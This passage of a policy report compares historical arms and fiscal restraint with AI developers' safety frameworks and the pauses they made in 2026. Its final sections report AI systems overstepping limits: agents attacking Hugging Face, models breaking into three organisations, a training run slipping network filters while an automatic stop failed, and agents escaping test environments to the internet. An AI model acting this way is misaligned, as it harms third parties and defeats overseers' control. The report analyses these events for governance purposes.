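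His superior, Thomas DiNanno, told senators in March that the administration had not decided what a testing programme would look like, and did not rule out underground explosions. He accused Russia and China of secretly testing underground, with Chinese yields in the hundreds of tons, and called this an "intolerable disadvantage" for a country that was not testing. The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests* reports that both governments deny the accusation and some experts doubt it.

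In May the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said there was still no technical need for explosive tests but that the president might have other reasons, according to TASS. The head of the agency that maintains US warheads opposes resuming tests. An American test would also free other states to test. Russia has repeatedly said it would respond in kind, and the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes a warning of a chain reaction among nuclear-armed states.

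Much now depends on whether anyone can detect a small test. Exploding a bomb inside a large underground cavity weakens the seismic waves, in theory by a factor of up to about 70, so a 300-ton explosion could look like one of about 4 tons. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment that imitated this method with conventional explosives to improve detection. The explosives were about 300 metres below the Nevada desert, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, which adds that the US government had still not said whether nuclear explosions would resume.

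The "equal basis" condition ties American restraint to conduct that is hard to observe, and some of the officials who judge the evidence already think restraint puts their country at a disadvantage. A mistaken accusation could end a pause that every country had kept. But if the charge is true, the United States has been keeping a stricter limit than its rivals, and for some of that time it didn't know this.

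### The parallel cuts of 1991

In September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range missiles. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He acted without waiting for a treaty because he feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its own weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, announced similar steps within nine days, and Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, added to them in January 1992.

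Bush gave up weapons that had lost most of their use. Many had been intended to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany, and Germany was now united. He committed to the cuts before the Soviets replied, but he also invited Gorbachev to match them. This was the mutual restraint Gorbachev had hoped for in 1985. The main difference was that both governments now wanted to get rid of the weapons.

The cuts were not inspected, so nobody outside Russia knows exactly how fully it carried out its share. American officials say it never finished eliminating its ground forces' warheads. Western estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 usually exceeded 10,000 warheads. In 2026 the American military estimated that Russia had up to 2,000. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls this the first official American disclosure of Russian warhead numbers in more than three decades. The Congressional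 Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* also cites an independent estimate of 1,477 and an American finding that there was no sign yet of a large increase.

Russia has therefore kept much of the reduction even if it breached some of the promises. It has refused to negotiate further limits because it regards these weapons as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces, so it gives up more than the United States does under the same limit. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that DiNanno also called Russia's larger arsenal an "intolerable disadvantage". Congress has ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for attack submarines, which would reverse part of the American reduction.

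New START, the treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. Russia said it would still keep to the caps if the United States did, but a State Department official said he knew of no such understanding, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official*.

### A limit that survived a rival's cheating

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and restricted American research on them to defence. The United States destroyed its stock over the next few years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975, banned the weapons for all its members but had no inspectors.

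The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The American limit is still in place, although by the logic of the prisoner's dilemma the United States should have dropped it once it learned of the Soviet programme.

One explanation is that the weapons had little military value for the United States, although secret field trials had shown that they could kill on a large scale. Jonathan Tucker, in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), finds it more plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb", a cheap weapon with which poorer countries could offset the American nuclear arsenal. Because the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, it had little to gain from biological weapons and could lose a great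 deal if they spread.

The Soviet Union's success in hiding its breach partly explains why the limit lasted through the 1970s, but not why it lasted after that. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, but American officials suspected a weapons plant and said so publicly. In 1989 a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments confronted Moscow privately the next year, but they did not restart their own programmes, even though the Soviet Union still existed.

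The treaty and later American law probably helped the limit last. After 1975 a president who wanted biological weapons back would have had to leave a convention that most countries supported or break it in secret. From 1990 American law also made such weapons a crime. But the limit had already lasted five years before the treaty took effect, and the treaty did not stop the Soviet Union's program. The treaty seems to have reinforced a choice that the United States already wanted to keep.

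American restraint did not convince the Soviet side either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. Nixon's unconditional limit therefore did little to restrain the Soviet Union, although it made the convention easier to negotiate.

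### Borrowing limits and temptation at home

The pressure on budget rules comes from domestic politics rather than from rival states. Germany's politicians can always win votes by spending now and leaving the debt to their successors, but the country does not lose customers or military strength when France borrows more.

The German government demanded the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 before it would give up the mark for the euro. The pact limited budget deficits to 3 per cent of national output except in severe downturns. It had legal force, but only the members' finance ministers could impose its penalties on each other's countries. By 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the limit. That November the European Commission, the European Union's executive, proposed the next step towards fines. The ministers did not give the proposal enough support to pass, and suspended the procedure.

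The European Court of Justice annulled the suspension in July 2004 because the ministers had not followed the required procedure. The court also held that the ministers had not been required to adopt the Commission's proposals, so it could not make them punish any government. In 2005 the governments gave offenders more time and accepted more reasons for exceeding the limit. The deficits were easy to observe, but some of the ministers who voted could expect to need leniency themselves. Other members' breaches weakened the limit by making punishment less likely, even though they gave Germany no extra reason to borrow.

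*Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules* (2023), by Martin Larch, Janis Malzubris and Stefano Santacroce, found that governments had complied with four European rules on deficits, debt and spending in only a little more than half of cases since 1998. Denmark and Sweden did much better than France and Italy. Compliance has not clearly improved since the study. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, twelve of the 27 members had a deficit of at least 3 per cent of GDP in 2024, including France at 5.8 per cent.

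A limit can influence governments that often break it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018) that the European Union's deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP made very large deficits less common. It also made surpluses less common, perhaps because governments treated the limit as a target.

Germany adopted a stricter rule for itself in 2009, a constitutional debt brake that limited the federal deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of national output from 2016. Amending it required a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament. Germany's public debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, though growth and low interest rates made that easier. Critics blamed the brake for decaying railways and bridges.

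Germany's parliament used the debt brake's escape clause from 2020 to 2023, first for the pandemic and then for the energy crisis. In November 2023, the Constitutional Court stopped the government from moving €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The government could not easily reinterpret the limit after that, and its coalition broke up a year later in a dispute over the budget.

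In March 2025 Germany's main parties changed the constitution to loosen the debt brake. They exempted defence and related spending above 1 per cent of output and created a €500 billion infrastructure fund outside the brake, to be spent over twelve years. Friedrich Merz, the incoming chancellor, had campaigned in favour of the brake. He sought the vote in the outgoing parliament because opponents would have had enough seats in the new one to block the deal.

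The 0.35 per cent figure is still in the constitution, but it limits borrowing much less. If defence spending reaches 3.5 per cent of output, as the government has planned for 2029, 2.5 points of that will be exempt. The infrastructure fund adds about 1 point a year on average. The federal government could then borrow roughly eleven times what the original rule allowed.

The defence exemption was mainly a response to Russia and to doubts about American protection, while most of the infrastructure fund met long-standing domestic demands. The two motives are hard to separate completely, because alarm about Russia gave politicians an opportunity to settle both issues at once. Even so, the order of events suggests that the threat from a rival led politicians to act within weeks, after years of domestic complaint had failed to move them.

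### What seven cases can support

Three of the five arms limits have lasted, counting the 1991 cuts, which were only partly kept. Even if these five were a random sample, the share of all such limits that last could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. They are not a random sample, because historians tend to remember limits that involved superpowers or dramatic announcements.

All three lasting limits required the United States to give up little. But two of them also began as the Cold War was ending, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much the limits lasted because the United States gave up little and how much because rivalry had weakened. It would also be circular to infer that a weapon had little value from the fact that a state gave it up. The test pause provides better evidence than most, since the directors of the weapons laboratories have certified every year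 that they do not need to test.

A single case can still refute a general claim. The 1969 renunciation refutes the claim that no state will keep a limit once it knows its rival has broken it. Gorbachev's moratorium shows that a state can restrain itself openly for a long time without its rival doing the same. In none of the arms cases did a state keep a limit for decades while its leaders believed the limit endangered it.

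## What have AI developers promised, and how have the promises changed?

AI developers have offered to hold back the product they compete on. That is harder than keeping the arms limits that lasted, which required little of the states that kept them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, pledged to decide what level of risk from their most capable models would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company was to set out the details in its own safety framework.

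### How an if-then framework works

Most safety frameworks consist of if-then rules. A developer names a capability threshold, tests its models against it and specifies the safeguards that a model above the threshold needs. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer waits. People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can accept such a rule, because it requires nothing until the dangerous ability appears. This delay also makes the rule prone to time inconsistency, because the developer gains trust and recruits staff as soon as it makes the promise but may not have to give anything up for years.

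One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), for example, was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it had to treat the model as above it.

Such a model needed safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which had to make it hard for users to get dangerous help and for criminals to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place immediately, it could use an equally safe temporary substitute, such as blocking some answers. If it couldn't do that either, it had to replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't secure them. It also had to pause training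 any model at least as capable until the security measures were ready.

The rules were much less complete for more dangerous models. Anthropic expected these models to need ASL-4 safeguards, but had not yet worked out what most of those safeguards would be.

### A growing exception for careless rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The policy made only one exception based on what others did, which the policy researchers Williams and Freund quote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it.

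The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider escape clause, which no longer required the rival developer to be malicious. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, and this created a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and make a serious effort to persuade the American government to regulate.

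In version 2.1 this clause is in footnote 17, attached to a sentence saying that Anthropic's board may change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. So Anthropic could get out of its pause commitment either by using the footnote or by having its board rewrite the policy.

Other early revisions are harder to classify. In 2024 Anthropic doubled the longest interval between full tests from three months to six, but added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by the few employees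 capable of it. That may be right, but a company struggling to meet its own standard would also have wanted the change then.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pause commitment it had held for two years and five months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections in the first group and moved stronger security, designed to stop theft by governments, into the second.

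Anthropic must now also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its overall judgement of how dangerous its models are and its reasons for going ahead. If that judgement relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must both approve it. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists further goals, which Anthropic describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

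An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe | Yes, if needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
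| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | Match or exceed their safety | Yes, until it can |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model, a careful rival is six months behind and a careless one is a month behind. The first duty does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead, and the second does not apply because one competitor is careless. Anthropic may still choose to wait, but the policy does not require it to, even though a close race with a careless rival is the situation in which people worry most about safety.

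The second duty is also hard to trigger because it depends on every relevant competitor. If each of four competitors independently has an 80 per cent chance of showing that its models are safe, the chance that all four do is only 41 per cent. One competitor's effort may therefore not change what Anthropic has to do.

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals did not keep up, whereas under the new one it starts from a lower level and goes higher only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic thus replaced an escape clause with something close to a start condition. The two differ most when a firm has poor evidence about its rivals, and Anthropic expects to often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies.

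The burden of proof has also shifted. In 2025, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, whereas now it does not have to delay if it is unsure what its rivals are doing.

### The revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, for a total of eight revisions in less than three years. Not all of them loosened it. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations in the appendix, though this is not a duty. Later that month it gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the group entitled to see the full reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

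Some revisions made a threshold harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that significantly helps expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons far more destructive than Covid-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, but the weapon only has to be about as destructive as Covid-19.

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to define. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused a large part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if AI systems had been improving ninefold each year by some overall measure, they would now have to improve 81-fold.

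Now suppose that human-led progress has slowed to threefold a year, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the pace humans would have achieved alone, yet the overall pace is the same as before. Anthropic decided in July that this case would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. The decision also affects when the duties to delay can apply, because the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable".

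### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's defence

In a post published with version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It described AI risk as a collective action problem, because the danger depends on what all developers do, and a careful developer that paused might lose its place to others. Anthropic conceded in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution but thought the evidence too weak to persuade other companies or governments to act. In Barrett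 and Dannenberg's experiment, cooperation likewise collapsed when players did not know where the danger began.

Some safeguards for later models may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a finding by RAND, a research institute, that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would require all developers to take precautions, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

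Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, is an Anthropic employee and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral witness. He accepts that giving up the implied promise to pause was the biggest change in version 3.0, and that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made commitments it could not back out of later. But he says he always saw the first policy as a draft that might change completely. He had hoped that voluntary rules would lead to regulation that bound everybody, and in his earlier writing he had recommended escape clauses until that happened.

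Karnofsky also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Version 3.0 does not remove this problem, since Anthropic can still avoid the duties in the appendix by concluding that its model is not quite "highly capable".

### Had people been told that the policy was binding?

Critics objected more to what Anthropic had let people believe than to the arguments for a conditional limit. One recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. Others said that people had made career decisions because of the policy. These critics thought that by calling it a "living document", Anthropic had prepared readers for better tests and safeguards, but not for the loss of the central promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few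 specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

The written record supports the critics' account of the impression Anthropic gave. Version 2.1 opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and the competitor clause does not appear until page 13. But the same page gives the board the power to change the policy, so a careful reader could have known that the promise depended on the board's willingness to keep it.

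Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think Anthropic made its commitment look more binding than it was and failed to correct people who took it that way. They disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and because they prefer an honest policy to a promise to pause that they had doubted Anthropic would keep.

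They also think Anthropic could have promised more without making it depend on what its competitors do, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases very capable models. Neither would put it far behind its rivals. The collective action argument justifies attaching conditions to limits that would seriously disadvantage a company, but it doesn't justify leaving out limits that would have little effect on its position.

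### What the other developers have promised

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The promise was meant to prevent a race in the final stages of development, but OpenAI itself would have to judge whether a rival was careful enough to qualify.

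OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 added a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the clause narrower than permission to lower the bar if a rival ships first, which is how The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), an anonymous critical guide, describes such a clause. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. In August 2026 it announced a revision of its safety rules, after some of its AI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

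Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, provided for a hold on development or release, or for other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version made a hold only one possible response. Google DeepMind also warned, a year before Anthropic's version 3.0, that its own use of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

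Meta's framework of February 2025 had the strictest wording. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe if the company could not reduce the risk. Although the clause does not mention competitors, their models affect whether it applies, because a model does not "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if another developer's model already offers the same help. xAI's framework of August 2025 has a numerical standard. To be fit for release, a model must answer fewer than one in twenty test requests for restricted information, such as help with biological weapons.

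| Framework | Trigger | Required action | Competitor clause | Who may amend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Company cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | Add safeguards; restrict the model and pause training if they are not ready | May lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Highly capable" model | Delay if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are safe | Part of the trigger | Board, after consulting the Trust |
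| OpenAI, April 2025 | Model could make severe harm easier ("High") or open new routes to it ("Critical") | Safeguards before release; for "Critical", during development too | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Model reaches a critical capability level | Internal approval of a safety case before release; a hold is possible | Adoption may depend on other developers | Google |
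| Meta, February 2025 | Model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Stop development if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Only through the word "uniquely" | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | Model answers one in twenty restricted requests or more | Bring the rate down before release | None attached to this standard | xAI |

The wording in the other columns has mattered less than it might have because, as the last column shows, every developer can change its own framework. However, some laws now require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

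### The review of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, asks outside experts twice a year to grade the leading developers. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June, mostly from public documents. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

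The review found that four of the nine companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made those pledges depend on competitors. The review recommends that four of the other five companies publish a full framework, which they had not yet done. The remaining company, xAI, had a framework and was not listed among those that had retreated. The reviewers still graded its framework below those of the four that were listed, because they found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

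| Company | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic gave up the best-known pause commitment and still received the highest grade. The grades cover how well a framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks as well as what it promises, so a good grade does not show that a developer has kept its earlier promises. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul pledge to publish a framework by February 2025, but more than a year after that deadline the review found none. This clear breach has drawn far less attention than Anthropic's amendment.

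Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. It also reports that the French developer Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. Both points are reasons for caution about the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing old and new texts. The comparison is clear for Anthropic but less clear for OpenAI, because its 2025 framework still required safeguards during the development of the most dangerous models.

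The review also found that newer offers of restraint are deadlocked by the conditions set for starting them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But no company promised to go first, and each offer depended on other well-resourced developers, in the United States, China and elsewhere, stopping at the same time under terms that all could verify.

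### Was competition the cause?

Competition, learning and politics could each explain why the frameworks changed. If developers were mainly learning, they would have changed the rules that experience had shown to be wrong, sometimes making them stricter. Many of Anthropic's smaller revisions fit this, such as the changes to its test schedule and the repeated attempts to define automated research. Learning also explains why Anthropic lost confidence in its thresholds, but not why its duty to delay now depends on rivals. If Anthropic had only learned that its thresholds were vague, it could have drawn clearer ones and kept its promise to pause.

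The discovery that a company cannot put some safeguards in place alone does not explain the change in the promises either, because a developer with no rivals could wait until governments helped or the technology improved. Waiting is a serious problem mainly because a rival may get ahead in the meantime.

Government pressure seems unlikely to explain Anthropic's policy change in early 2026. The company released version 3.0 in the same week that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless it loosened its restrictions on military use. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the two events were connected. But Hegseth's demand concerned autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and Anthropic did not give way on either. A complete rewrite of the policy also takes longer than a few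 days.

Anthropic also cites the lack of regulation, which is a better political explanation but still depends on competition. If a law had made every developer wait, Anthropic would have had less reason to fear falling behind by waiting. The timing also suggests that politics did not start the drift. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, before the election that brought a government less inclined to regulate to Washington.

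The promises Anthropic did not drop are the best evidence that competition led it to drop the others. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals are equally careful. In both cases, a delay would cost it revenue but would not help rivals gain much on it. A company that only wanted to save money would have dropped those promises too. This evidence is weaker if both situations are rare, because Anthropic may then have retained promises it never expects to carry out.

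Williams and Freund count eleven companies that adopted a safety framework after Anthropic did, so part of the hoped-for race to the top happened. The promise to pause did not take hold in the same way, as one would expect if companies have more reason to be transparent when their rivals are, but no more reason to delay when their rivals do.

Competition for money may matter as much as competition for the lead. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* relays an argument that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate limits that reduce their returns. On this view, even a developer well ahead of its rivals would struggle to keep a costly promise, because it would still need to raise money for its next model. Anthropic's commitment to delay while in the lead would then be the most important one to monitor, because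 Anthropic could not cite pressure from rivals as a reason to drop it.

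## Have AI developers held back when it cost them?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed work that they could have sold or used to build better models. These episodes are better evidence of restraint than the wording of a safety framework, because a company that stops work gives something up while its rivals continue. How much it gives up depends on what it stops, for how long, and what it does in the meantime.

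| What the company held back | How long | What prompted it | Did a written rule require it? | Known cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | About four months, to June | Its skill at finding security flaws | No | Part of a lead of several months | Meta released Muse Spark |
| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | Two weeks; largest run until 28 August | Hugging Face attack; a model near a danger threshold | Partly | Research delays; extra computing | xAI released Grok 4.6 |
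| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Its models had broken into three organisations | None known | Unknown | OpenAI paused training too |
| OpenAI: training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days from 20 September | A model got onto the internet | Only in part | "Real", but no figure | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Missed its planned October date | It did not keep to authorised tasks | None known | A product launch | Google released Gemini 4 models |
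| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No incident; a stricter standard | None cited | Unknown | Google released Gemini 4 Neon |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until misuse filters improve | Filters below its standard | Possibly | Later launches | As above |
| Anthropic: use of new models in capabilities research | 14 days per model, as a trial | Fear of AI improving itself unsupervised | No | Probably small so far | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

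### OpenAI's pauses

By August, early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, might be good enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest level in the company's framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

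A written rule had some force here, because the framework calls for safeguards while a Critical model is still in development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also linked the pause to a commitment to step in when models' abilities advance faster than safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. But the evidence about Astra was preliminary, so OpenAI could probably have argued that the rule did not apply yet.

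OpenAI said the new security measures caused significant costs and delays to its research, and that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covered. The company continued with smaller training runs, so it did not lose the whole two weeks. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* reports that OpenAI would not say exactly when the slowdown began, so outsiders cannot tell how much the pause delayed Astra. Astra began to reach customers on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement.

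The September pause followed a smaller incident. A model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog and used a gap in the network filters to question an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic stop failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said its teams should pause suspicious activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

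OpenAI then went beyond stopping the one run and paused training of its most capable models for 11 days, using the time to have AI agents attack its defences. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that these agents escaped their test environments and reached the live internet, which led to repairs. So the pause had a practical use, whatever it did for OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI alone decided when the repairs were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in its systems earlier in the year and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

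In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That defect could have driven customers away or led to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision. OpenAI kept developing its other products. When Google launched its latest model, Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* compared it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol.

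### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest known delay came before any of these pauses. In April it announced Claude Mythos but gave only about 40 companies access, because the model could expose hidden flaws in widely used software (CNA's *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters*). Anthropic said its safety policy did not require this. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that it had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter sceptical of Anthropic). This is Amodei's own estimate, though four months is a long delay in this industry.

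In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks. Like OpenAI's pauses, this one followed a failure the company had to fix anyway.

In a delay announced on 30 November, Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to follow its developers' intentions. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier,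 Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should slow down but that stopping altogether was "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between 12 and 23 per cent of the six-to-twelve-month lead he sees over Chinese developers. The loss may be smaller because small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If that research improves the training data or methods, Anthropic may recover some of the time.

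Moving staff may be a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic than the delay. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders of the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the first group's move was indefinite.

Anthropic announced a pause in releases as well as the postponed training, which some headlines mistook for a postponed release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic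 may have paused releases because its policy still requires protection against some kinds of misuse. However, it still had recent products to sell during the pause, because it had released updated versions of its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

The third measure is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Staff can still use the old model, so the time lost depends on how much faster research would go with the new one. The company loses 2.3 days if the new model would make research 20 per cent faster, and seven if it would double the speed.

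Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. If a model doubled the speed of research, each developer would lose 30 to 45 days of progress by waiting. Anthropic accepts a short wait alone and proposes a longer one if its rivals must wait too, as collective action theory would predict. A voluntary wait will also become harder to keep as models get better at research, because developers will be more tempted to use them at once.

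### Share prices and Google's releases

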